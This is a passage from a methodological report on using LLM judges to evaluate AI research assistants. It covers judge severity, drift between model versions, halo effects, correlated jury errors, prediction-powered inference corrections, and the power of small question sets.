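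These are five of the twelve judges on the Portuguese essays:

| Judge | Average difference from the human score | Correlation with the human score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The judges' average scores span 219 points from the most lenient to the most severe, yet all twelve correlations are between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to a rater's scores does not change the correlation, so someone choosing a judge by correlation would see little difference between Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

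The human scores for these essays came from online marking services, and nothing is known about the individual markers, so the zero point is uncertain. This doesn't affect the spread between judges. Two trained people had scored each English essay, and their averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages on the same essays spanned 15–33% of it. Part of that difference arises because there were eleven judges and only two people, but the judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times the one estimated from the human pair.

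Scaled to a 1–5 range, 219 points would be almost 0.9 points, more than twice the largest gap between AnalyticsGPT and its baseline. As with experts, if the same judge scores both systems, being harsher or more lenient by a constant amount doesn't change the gap between them. It does change each system's average, so a score such as 4.40 may depend more on the choice of judge than on the tool.

Judges' severity can also vary with the quality of the answer. On two of the four sets of English essays, judges were harsher on good essays than on weak ones, which would shrink the gap in scores between a good system and a poor one. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse.

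Language-model judges can be harsher or more lenient than human graders. Eleven of the twelve judges were harsher than the human reference in Portuguese, and all eleven were harsher in English, whereas AnalyticsGPT's jury was more lenient than the experts. When Sunkavalli had judges give the Portuguese essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity changed by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. Evaluators have to measure severity on their own rubric and answers, because a figure from another study is unlikely to apply.

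### Model versions, repeated runs and halo

A new version of a model can be a very different judge. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same companies:

| Change of judge | Shift in average score (of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

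All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. Agreement with people also changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would change and agreement would not.

If a team scores its baseline with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in spring and its tool with Sonnet 4.6 in autumn, a fall of 133 points in 1,000 would lower the tool's score by about 0.5 on a 1–5 scale, enough to turn any of AnalyticsGPT's leads into a loss. The team should score both systems with the same version at about the same time, and rescore the baseline whenever the judge changes. Rescoring a fixed set of answers will usually reveal an unannounced model update. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point shift needed about 100.

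Old model versions can also become unavailable. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, so that model never scored the English essays. A team should save every score and the judge's full output, since it may not be able to run the same judge again.

Running the same judge several times makes its score more stable. Nine of the twelve judges needed only one run to reach a reliability of 0.8 with themselves, and the other three needed two. Much of the variation between runs came from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. One judge gave identical scores every time at a temperature of zero.

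Averaging more runs makes a judge's score more precise but not more accurate, because the average settles on whatever that judge tends to give. If experts would give an answer 4.4 and the judge's scores centre on 3.6, the average of a hundred runs will be very close to 3.6. The best judge's three-run average was closer to the human scores than the two trained people's scores were to each other in only one of the four sets of English essays. In the Portuguese scores, differences between runs accounted for 7.8% of the variation, and repeated runs reduce only that part. Differences in severity accounted for 16.7%, and judges' disagreements over particular essays for 14.3%.

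With four criteria there is also the risk of halo, which occurs when a general impression of an answer influences scores that should be separate. A judge impressed by tidy tables might raise its score for claim validity as well as coherence. Sunkavalli looked for correlations between criteria that remained after accounting for the quality of the essay. In the planned comparison, judges had more halo than trained people (0.26 against 0.15), but the judges had scored Portuguese essays and the people English ones. When the judges scored the same English essays on the same traits as the people, the result reversed:

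| English essay set | Judges (median) | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. When the human raters were analysed alone, their figures were between 0.00 and 0.26, so the measure depends heavily on which other raters are included. Sunkavalli also ran the second comparison only after seeing the result of the first.

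In a small test, scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the judges' median halo, from 0.31 to 0.16, and reduced it for five of the six cheaper models tested. This multiplies the number of calls by the number of criteria, which is affordable at these prices.

### How many independent judges a jury is worth

Ly and colleagues used a jury partly because earlier research had found that panels of models agree with people more closely than single models do. But averaging judges' scores, like averaging experts' scores, cancels only the errors the scorers don't share.

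Suppose each of n judges makes errors that average zero and have variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is r. The variance of the jury's mean error is then

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With independent judges it would be σ²/n. The jury is therefore worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges, which is its effective sample size. In the Spearman-Brown formula for experts, r described how well raters agreed, so a high value was good. Here it describes how far they make the same mistakes, so a low value is better.

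Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. The panel's effective size is therefore 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent judges.

| Judges | Effective size if r = 0.1 | Effective size if r = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| No limit | 10.0 | 2.6 |

If AnalyticsGPT's jurors shared errors to the same degree, the four of them would be worth 1.8 independent judges.

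The nine judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli estimates that judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% if they had voted independently. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two further datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. An evaluator needs correct answers to find out which judge is best. Without them, a panel still offers some protection against choosing a bad one.

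Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they appeared. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, the error rate would have been about 0.02%.

Choosing models from different companies helped very little. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs across companies, and the most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. More sophisticated voting rules also didn't help much. The best stable method Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent votes.

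Kohli's judges picked labels or chose between two answers, so the 0.391 may not apply to scores from 1 to 5. The label counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, so on ambiguous items some of the "errors" may have been reasonable readings that the models shared. Ambiguity can't explain most of the result, though, because on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective size was still only 2.67.

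An evaluator can estimate r for a rubric by subtracting the experts' average from each judge's score and correlating the differences across judges. If the experts are unreliable, this will overstate r, since a mistake by the experts makes every judge look wrong in the same direction. The formula also doesn't account for judges being too harsh or too generous in the same way. If all four judges score half a point too high, their average will too, and adding more judges with the same bias won't correct it.

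### Where judges have done well

Luan and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro make the same yes/no judgements as their financial analysts. On average, a model and an analyst agreed 84.8% of the time (kappa 0.69), compared with 81.1% for two analysts (kappa 0.62). The models' majority judgement matched the analysts' majority judgement on 90.4% of items.

A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each yes-or-no item has a right answer, and each expert independently gets it wrong 10% of the time. Two experts will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items. A judge that is independently wrong 5% of the time will agree with either expert on 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%. Higher agreement could therefore mean that the judge makes fewer errors than the experts, or that it sides with whatever most experts tend to think, even when they are wrong.

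The analysts also tended to disagree on the items where the models disagreed. When all three models gave the same verdict, the analysts were also unanimous 83.4% of the time. When the models split, the analysts split in 60.2% of cases. A team with little expert time could spend it on the items where the models split, as long as it also checks some unanimous ones.

Artiles and colleagues found a similar result on the harder task of choosing between whole reports. Their judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with individual experts on 68% of judgements, while two experts agreed with each other on 58%. It also matched the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs of reports. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for the 68% is 54% to 80%. The judge may therefore have agreed with the experts no more often than they agreed with each other, though even that would be respectable given how little the experts agreed.

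Inexpensive judges can be enough when they have an answer to check against. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had two smaller models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, grade answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences between the judges explained 0.2%. Larger models gave almost the same scores.

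Lin then removed parts of the rubric for twelve of the questions. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer hardly changed reliability, which went from 0.880 to 0.888. Removing the official answer as well lowered reliability to 0.628 and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. Judges could still separate good answers from bad on a mathematics question, which they could solve themselves, but on questions they could check only against the official answer, the score differences between answers shrank to about a third.

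A citation count belongs with those questions, since a model can't work out from general knowledge how many papers two authors wrote together. If the evaluator runs an independent query and puts the number in the rubric, even a cheap judge model can probably check the answer.

No human marker scored the answers in Lin's study, so it doesn't show that the judges agree with people. In the control tests, blank answers always got zero and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks. But the judges didn't separate one model's essays from another's with any version of the rubric. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart.

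### The Polish legal exam

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models take the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment in a sample case. The official examining committee and GPT-4o each marked the drafts out of 100, with 50 needed to pass.

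| Judgment written by | Committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

The committee failed all three drafts and scored the best 29 points above the worst. GPT-4o passed all three with high marks, and its scores differed by only five points. The committee and GPT-4o gave fairly similar scores for style and language, but not for the use of legal provisions. The committee found misapplied and even non-existent articles of law and gave every draft 0 out of 30 for that criterion, while GPT-4o gave every draft 28.

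GPT-4o gave the weak drafts high marks that differed little from one another, even though it had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. A reference answer therefore isn't always enough to make a judge's scores reliable. The study used only one judge and three drafts, so it can't establish how often a judge would fail this badly. AnalyticsGPT's jury showed a similar pattern of high marks with little difference between answers.

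### What separates the good results from the bad

The studies differ in several ways, so any explanation is tentative. The most convincing one is how much each judgement involved. Luan and colleagues asked whether a report met one specific criterion, and Lin's judges mostly matched answers to a known solution. GPT-4o had to score a legal argument out of 30. That meant it had to identify cited articles that didn't exist or didn't apply, including invented ones the model solution wouldn't list, and then assess how much each error mattered.

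The age of the models may also matter. Luan and colleagues' judges were much newer than GPT-4o, and Lin's small judges were newer still. But a newer judge isn't necessarily better. On Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were further from the human scores than Claude Sonnet 4.5's were.

The AnalyticsGPT evaluation had most of the unfavourable conditions. Its judges were small or old, its five levels describe several qualities at once, and there was no answer key. The remedy for a new evaluation is to give judges the parts of the rubric that they can check:

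| Judgement | What to give the judge | Who should score it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer name the right co-author and number of papers? | The result of an independent query | Judge, with spot checks |
| Does each figure match the retrieved data? | The retrieved data | Judge, with spot checks |
| Does the answer address both universities? | The question and answer | Judge, with spot checks |
| Is a below-average author "notable"? | The citation figures and the world average | Judge, if a pilot shows that it catches the error |
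| Do the extra insights help this user? | Nothing that would settle it | Experts |

### Checking a judge against experts

An evaluator can try to validate a judge by showing people its scores and asking whether they seem reasonable. This is quicker than having people score the answers themselves, but it nearly always makes the judge look more reliable.

In the earlier example, an expert gave ten answers three 5s, four 4s, two 3s and one 2. If a judge gives every answer a 4, and the expert accepts any score within a point of their own, the expert will call nine of the ten scores reasonable. Yet the judge has a kappa of zero and would have given the same scores without reading the answers. A judge that can't distinguish good answers from bad ones can therefore get a high endorsement rate, especially when most answers are good.

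Seeing the judge's score first can also change the expert's opinion. When near-experts in Hwang and colleagues' study switched to an LLM judge's answer on review, some may have recognised a real mistake, while others may have deferred to the judge. The Polish examiners first thought the drafts were legally sound and found the errors only on closer reading. Someone asked to approve a score of 88 might not read closely enough to find such errors.

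A better test is to have at least two experts score a random sample of answers from both systems before they see the judge's scores. The evaluator can then compare the judge's scores with each expert's, and the experts' scores with each other, on each criterion. Scoring 60 answers, two for each of 30 questions, would take each expert about ten hours. The sample should also include some of the flawed answers from the rubric's pilot, because a judge that gives every answer a 5 can look accurate if all the answers are good.

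## Combining expert scores with model scores

Each mean in the AnalyticsGPT results table mixes the scores of two experts with those of the jury. Ly and colleagues don't explain how they combined them, but the statistics from their significance tests fit 252 scores per system. That is three for each of the 84 answers, one from each expert and one from the jury. If so, the experts supply two thirds of every mean and the jury one third, and the gap between the systems splits the same way:

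pooled gap = ⅔ × experts' gap + ⅓ × jury's gap

For coverage the pooled gap is 0.34, so the experts' gap must be 0.51 minus half the jury's gap. Every row of this table is consistent with the published result:

| Jury's gap in coverage | Experts' gap in coverage |
|---|---|
| −0.20 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0.51 |
| 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 1.02 | 0 |

If the jury gave both systems the same average score, the gap in the experts' scores was 1.5 times the published one, but it was much smaller than published if the jury scored the tool far above the baseline. The last row is unlikely, because a lenient jury would hardly have given the baseline an average below 4. Ly and colleagues don't publish the experts' means, so a reader can't tell which of the other rows is closest to the actual scores.

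Kappas of zero for coherence and claim validity suggest that the jury gave all of AnalyticsGPT's answers a 5. If so, it can't have scored the baseline higher, and the gap between the two systems in the experts' scores is at most 1.5 times the pooled gap, or about 0.32 for coherence and 0.56 for claim validity. The experts' mean scores for AnalyticsGPT would then be (3 × 4.59 − 5) / 2 = 4.39 for coherence and 4.34 for claim validity, roughly 0.2 below the published figures.

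The jury has a weight of one third because it counts as one rater alongside two experts. If Ly and colleagues had entered its four judges separately, models would have supplied two thirds of each mean without judging any better. Whatever its weight, a jury that gives every answer nearly the same score raises every mean by about the same amount and shrinks the differences between the experts' scores.

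### Using the judge to predict the experts

Prediction-powered inference gives the two kinds of score different jobs. The experts' scores are what the evaluator wants to know, and the judge's scores are cheap predictions of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the method for fields such as proteomics and astronomy, where careful measurements are scarce and machine predictions are plentiful. For a simple mean it is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used. It takes four steps:

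1. The judge scores every answer.
2. The evaluator draws a random subset, and experts score it without seeing the judge's scores.
3. The evaluator subtracts the experts' mean on the subset from the judge's mean on the same answers. The difference is an estimate of the judge's error.
4. The evaluator subtracts that error from the judge's mean on all the other answers.

As a formula,

corrected mean = J_rest − (J_sub − E_sub)

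where J_rest is the judge's mean on the answers that only it scored, and J_sub and E_sub are the judge's and the experts' means on the subset.

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and experts score a random 50 of the answers for coverage. The numbers are invented.

| Scores | Answers | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, answers the experts didn't score | 950 | 4.6 |
| Judge, experts' subset | 50 | 4.5 |
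| Experts, same subset | 50 | 4.0 |

The judge scores the subset 0.5 higher than the experts do, so the corrected mean is 4.6 − 0.5 = 4.1. The experts' scores alone would have given 4.0. The judge's scores raise the estimate by 0.1 because they suggest that the 50 sampled answers were slightly worse than the rest. The judge's leniency doesn't affect the estimate. If it had scored every answer another 0.2 higher, J_rest and J_sub would both have risen by 0.2, and the increases would have cancelled out.

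The result is unbiased, meaning correct on average, for any number of expert scores, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves for yes/no judgements. Its 95% interval is

±1.96 × √(s_d² / n + s_J² / m)

where s_d is the standard deviation of the judge's score minus the experts' score, s_J is the standard deviation of the judge's scores, n is the number of answers the experts scored and m is the number that only the judge scored. If the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, the judge's 0.8, and the two correlate at 0.8, then s_d is 0.6. The interval is ±0.17, against ±0.28 from the 50 expert scores alone.

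With a correlation of only 0.2, s_d would be 1.15 and the interval ±0.32, which is worse than ignoring the judge. A refinement called PPI++ deals with this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight, λ:

corrected mean = E_sub + λ × (J_rest − J_sub)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 gives the experts' mean. The evaluator estimates the best weight from the data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the best weight approaches 0 as a judge loses its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so a judge without that ability does little harm to the estimate.

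### Correcting the gap between two systems

To compare a tool with its baseline, the evaluator applies the same steps to the gap between their scores on each question. Suppose the judge's average gap is 0.10 in the tool's favor on the 950 questions that only it scored. On the 50 sampled questions, the judge's average gap is 0.05 and the experts' is 0.40. The judge's scores understate the tool's lead on the sample by 0.35, and adding this to 0.10 gives a corrected gap of 0.45. Experts must score both systems' answers to every sampled question for this to work.

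It is tempting to halve that work by measuring the judge's error on one system and applying the correction to both. Fiedler tested this shortcut with two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The table shows what an evaluator would have concluded with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
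|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction shared by both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++, with labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error much worse, and its interval still excluded the true value. The judge was 38 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one from Qwen, but only 9 points more likely for Gemma, so a correction that fitted one model was badly wrong for the other. Using separate labels for each model identified the right winner, but the estimated lead was too large and the interval just missed the true value, so correction can't fully make up for a judge this poor.

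Evaluators of research-analytics assistants should expect some difference of this kind. The AnalyticsGPT baseline failed more often by retrieving nothing, and a judge may spot an empty answer more easily than a fluent one that used the wrong filter.

### How many expert scores a judge is worth

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested these corrections in large simulations and built them into a software package, evalstats. For planning, Arawjo gives a formula for the effective sample size, the number of expert-scored answers that would be as informative as the mixed design:

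N_eff = N_lab / (1 − r²(1 − N_lab / N))

N_lab is the number of answers the experts score, N is the total number, and r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. For 84 expert-scored answers it gives:

| r² | N = 84 | N = 300 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 84 | 98 | 103 |
| 0.4 | 84 | 118 | 133 |
| 0.6 | 84 | 148 | 187 |

AnalyticsGPT's evaluation is in the first column. Its experts scored every answer, so N_lab / N is 1 and the r² term vanishes. Even an excellent jury would therefore have added nothing to the experts' scores. The jury could have helped only if the systems had also answered questions that the experts did not score.

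Scoring those extra answers would be cheap. At Sunkavalli's price per call, scoring both systems' answers to 1,000 questions once on all four criteria would cost about $33, or more if the answers were long. Finding the questions is harder, because the expert-scored ones have to be a random sample of the whole set. A team couldn't add 916 template questions from DBLP-QuAD to 84 mixed questions, since the judge's error on template questions may be quite different from its error on users' requests.

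Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if r² is at least 0.4, and not if it is below 0.2. In the simulations with 1,000 answers, an r² of 0.4 multiplied the effective number of expert scores by about 1.6 on average and by 1.36 in the least favourable case. An r² of 0.2 multiplied it by 1.06 in the least favourable case. On rating scales, these thresholds correspond to weighted kappas of roughly 0.6 and 0.43.

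These thresholds are hard to meet. Sunkavalli's twelve essay judges had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56, or r² values of 0.22 to 0.31, so all of them fall in the range where the gain is real but small. With the best judge, 84 expert scores in a set of 1,000 would be worth about 118.

Noise in the experts' scores also limits r². If a judge's errors are unrelated to the experts', its r² with their average score can't exceed the reliability of that average. For AnalyticsGPT's answers, the estimated reliability of the two experts' average is about 0.35 for both coverage and coherence, 0.51 for verifiability and 0.25 for claim validity. A judge that perfectly captured what the experts agreed on would therefore fall below the 0.4 threshold on three of the four criteria. Clearer criteria would improve such an evaluation more than a better judge would.

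When comparing two systems, the relevant r is the correlation across questions between the judge's and the experts' score gaps, where a gap is one system's score minus the other's. This can be lower than the correlation between their scores for single answers. Some questions are easy for both systems, and if the judge and the experts both give higher scores on those questions, their scores correlate more strongly. Subtracting one system's score from the other's removes that shared effect.

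*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* shows that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's scores with expert labels can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. This seriously constrains teams testing the newest models, because there may be no clearly stronger judge.

### Why high agreement doesn't make raw scores safe

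Researchers often report that an LLM judge agrees well with people and then run their statistics on its raw scores. Arawjo simulated this practice with judges that favoured one group, although all the groups were equally good. A test at the 5% level should therefore find a difference only 5% of the time. On five-point scales, the false-positive rate was highest when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect agreement. The rate returned to about 5% only when kappa was above 0.99. For yes/no scores, higher agreement reduced the false-positive rate, but it was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

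As a judge's agreement with experts improves, its random error falls faster than its bias. Suppose two equally good systems each answer 84 questions, and the judge's bias gives one of them an extra 0.15 points on average. If random error gives the score differences between the systems a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the average difference is 1.5/√84 = 0.16. The false lead of 0.15 is smaller than this, so it will usually not be statistically significant. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.05 and the false lead is nearly three times as large. The more precise judge agrees better with the experts but is much more likely to produce a significant result that is wrong.

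These rates depend on the biases that Arawjo put into the simulations. Judges without a bias towards one group kept their false positives near 5% at every level of agreement, but an evaluator can't tell from a kappa of 0.85 which sort of judge they have. Using expert scores where they existed and raw judge scores everywhere else didn't solve the problem either, because the bias remained in most of the data.

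A judge's bias can hide a real improvement or create the appearance of one. Arawjo constructs an example in which a student tells an interview-coaching program to write more plainly. For 60 practice sessions, an LLM judge scores the old and new feedback out of 25. By design, the new version is 1.5 points better, but it is shorter, and the judge favors longer feedback. The raw scores put the new version 0.08 points behind (95% interval −1.15 to 0.98), so the student would probably drop it. The student then scores a random 15 sessions by hand. Agreement with the judge looks excellent (intraclass correlation 0.83), but using the hand scores to correct the judge's bias puts the new version 1.43 points ahead (0.53 to 2.32).

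The example uses synthetic data, with a bias chosen to nearly cancel the improvement. Across 60 random versions of the example, the corrected estimate averaged 1.46 and the raw estimate averaged 0.24, but the correction changed the verdict in only about 63% of the versions.

The student did not need to identify length as the cause. Adjusting the judge's scores with a length formula would have required guessing that cause, and it can make results worse when longer answers really are better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried such an adjustment on machine-written summaries whose length correlated at 0.79 with people's quality scores. Recovery of the best summaries fell from 0.52 to 0.43.

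Arawjo's second example uses real scores. Trained raters had scored 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. The average scores for the four topics were nearly identical, between 3.06 and 3.15 on a five-point scale. Arawjo scored the same essays with six language models from six providers and averaged the results. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the weighted kappa between the models' average scores and the raters' scores was 0.66, which most researchers would call substantial agreement.

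| Analysis | p-value for any difference between topics | Pairs of topics that differ significantly |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores from the six models | 0.00019 | 3 of 6 |
| Corrected with 30 human-scored essays per topic | 0.31 | None |
| Human scores for all 860 essays | 0.47 | (no overall difference) |

The panel had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06. With hundreds of essays, these small biases were enough to create a highly significant finding. When Arawjo redrew the human-scored sample 300 times, the corrected analysis produced a false finding in 3.7% of the draws, the same rate as analyzing the human scores alone.

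Arawjo chose these topics because the raters had scored them almost equally, so the example can't show how often such findings occur. It does show that using a panel of models from different providers, giving the models example essays from outside the study, and choosing the human-scored sample at random did not prevent the bias, even together. AnalyticsGPT's largest gap, 0.37, is more than twice the bias in this example, but jury scores make up only a third of the weight in that gap, and we can't tell from the published figures how much of that third is bias.

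### What the correction depends on

The subset of answers that experts score has to be random. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2026) explains that the method is valid because of how the evaluator samples the subset, and that it needs no assumption about how the judge errs. If experts pick answers that look suspicious, they will measure the judge's error on those answers and apply it to all the others. In Arawjo's simulations, the corrected version of a standard paired test had an average false-positive rate near 5% with or without random selection, but the rate in individual scenarios was at most 12% with random selection and up to 22% without it.

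The team must also tune the judge on different answers from those used to calculate the correction. If the team adjusts the prompt until the judge agrees with the experts on the expert-scored sample, the judge will look more accurate on that sample than it is elsewhere, and the correction will be too small. The team can therefore reuse the 30 questions from the check against experts for the correction only if it doesn't change the judge afterwards. If it does, the experts need to score a new sample.

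Arawjo also recommends at least 30 questions for which experts have scored both systems' answers. The evalstats package does not report corrected results for fewer than 15. With so few labels, the estimate of the weight λ is unreliable, and PPI++ can do worse than the experts' scores alone. Running the judge repeatedly can't make up for too few expert labels. Zhang and Martinez had seven models judge the same items ten times each, and on their balanced test set the ten judgements carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

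If the judge and the experts give identical scores to all 30 sampled answers, the calculation treats the judge's error as exactly zero, but 30 answers are too few to establish that. Arawjo suggests adding two artificial items for each system, one scored a step too high by the judge and one a step too low, and disclosing the addition.

Finally, the experts' scores have to be good enough to serve as the standard, because the method adjusts the judge's scores towards the experts' even when the experts are wrong. If a judge marks down the sustainable energy answer for its "notable" authors and both experts miss the problem, the correction will treat the judge's lower score as an error and remove it. Arawjo advises scoring everything by hand, or with a trusted automatic measure, unless human raters can reach substantial agreement, conventionally a kappa above 0.6. AnalyticsGPT's experts were well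 short of that on every criterion.

The choice of headline figure then follows from how the team used its experts:

| What the experts scored | Headline result | Use of the judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer | The experts' means and gap | Published separately, to show how the judge compares |
| A random subset, with r² of 0.4 or more | The corrected means and gap | They narrow the interval |
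| A random subset, with r² between 0.2 and 0.4 | The corrected means and gap | They help a little |
| A random subset, with r² below 0.2 | The experts' means and gap on the subset | None, unless the team improves the judge and tests it on new answers |

For a corrected result, readers also need the judge's exact version and prompt, how the team drew the subset that experts scored, the number of expert scores for each system, and r² for each criterion. Publishing the judge's raw mean scores beside the corrected ones requires no extra scoring and lets readers see how far the correction moved the gap between systems.

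## How much a small question set can show

If Ly and colleagues had drawn a different 84 questions, both systems' averages would have been somewhat different. This variation is called sampling error, and it limits what a small evaluation can show even when every score is accurate.

The unit of analysis here is the question. If ten more experts scored the same answers, their scores would measure the quality of those answers more precisely but would not show how the systems would handle a new question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from an unlimited population of similar questions. The standard error is then the typical distance between the average score on n drawn questions and the average for the whole population. It equals s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores.

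AnalyticsGPT's average coverage score is 4.40, with a published spread of 0.95, so the standard error is 0.95/√84, or about 0.10. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, here from 4.20 to 4.60. If the evaluators repeated the exercise many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the population average.

### How pairing reduces the error

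Both systems answered the same questions, so an evaluator can subtract the baseline's score from the tool's on each one. The average of these differences is the gap between the two means, and its standard error is

SE = s_d / √n

where s_d is the standard deviation of the differences. By the usual rule for the variance of a difference,

s_d² = s_T² + s_B² − 2r·s_T·s_B

where s_T and s_B are the standard deviations of the tool's and the baseline's scores, and r is the correlation between the two systems' scores on the same question. A hard question tends to lower both scores, which makes r positive. Subtraction removes the shared difficulty, so the last term reduces the error. With r at zero, pairing gains nothing.

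Ly and colleagues don't publish r or s_d, but the published spreads for coverage (0.95 and 1.13) show how much r matters to the gap of 0.34:

| Correlation r | s_d | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.48 | 0.16 | 0.02 to 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.57 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.16 to 0.52 |

These intervals are probably too wide, because the published spreads appear to come from individual ratings, and each question's average rating would vary less. Even so, the true gap in coverage could plausibly be anywhere from slight to more than half a point. Miller recommends publishing the number of questions, the gap, its standard error, its interval and the correlation alongside the two means.

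The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Miller found that standard errors on a reading test with many questions about each passage were about three times as large after allowing for the grouping. Questions from the same DBLP-QuAD template are grouped in a similar way. If the 50 synthetic questions came in pairs from 25 templates, and the score differences for the two questions in each pair correlated at 0.5, they would carry as much information as 33 independent questions.

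### The smallest gap that 84 questions can detect

Power is the probability that an evaluation finds a significant gap when a real one of a given size exists. At the 5% level, the observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. Observed gaps scatter around the true one, so for 80% of them to clear that bar, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. The smallest gap detectable with 80% power is therefore

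δ = 2.80 × s_d / √n

With an s_d of 1, which is within the range in the table above, this gives:

| Questions | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 34 | 0.48 |
| 84 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 |

The published gaps in coverage (0.34) and claim validity (0.37) are just above the detection limit for 84 questions. The gaps in coherence (0.21) and verifiability (0.18) are well below it. If the tool were 0.2 points better on a criterion, an evaluation of this size would miss the improvement 55% of the time, so the lack of a significant result for coherence and verifiability is very weak evidence that the tool is no better on them.

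A gap can be statistically significant and still be smaller than the evaluation could reliably detect. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of two models that differ by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions, with a p-value of 0.049. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take about twice as many questions. If the true gap were equal to the observed gap, a repeat with 10,042 new questions would reach significance only about half the time.

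### Results by question type

AnalyticsGPT's notable advantage in coverage on single-intent questions is based on at most 34 questions, because all the single-intent questions came from the 34 that users supplied. The other types each have ten questions from DBLP-QuAD, plus any user questions of that type.

With ten questions, the smallest detectable gap is 0.89, or about 1.0 after allowing for the uncertainty in estimating s_d from so few questions. If the baseline's average coverage score on one question type matched its overall average of 4.06, the tool would have to average 4.95 out of 5 on that type for the evaluation to detect an improvement reliably. Even with all 34 user questions, the smallest detectable gap is 0.48.

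Showing that the tool's advantage is larger on one question type than on another takes even more data, because both advantages have sampling error. For two types with ten questions each, the advantages would have to differ by 2.80 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or 1.25 points. For the 34 user questions and the 50 synthetic ones, they would have to differ by 0.62 points.

A chart with many bars is also more likely to show a significant difference by chance. Six types and four criteria would give 24 gaps, and if the systems were equally good throughout, about one of the 24 would still be significant at the 5% level. After correcting for this, a difference must be larger to count as significant. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as substitutes for survey respondents, calculates that the smallest difference 100 paired cases can detect is 0.28 standard deviations in a single comparison,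 and 0.48 after correction for all the comparisons among 37 models.

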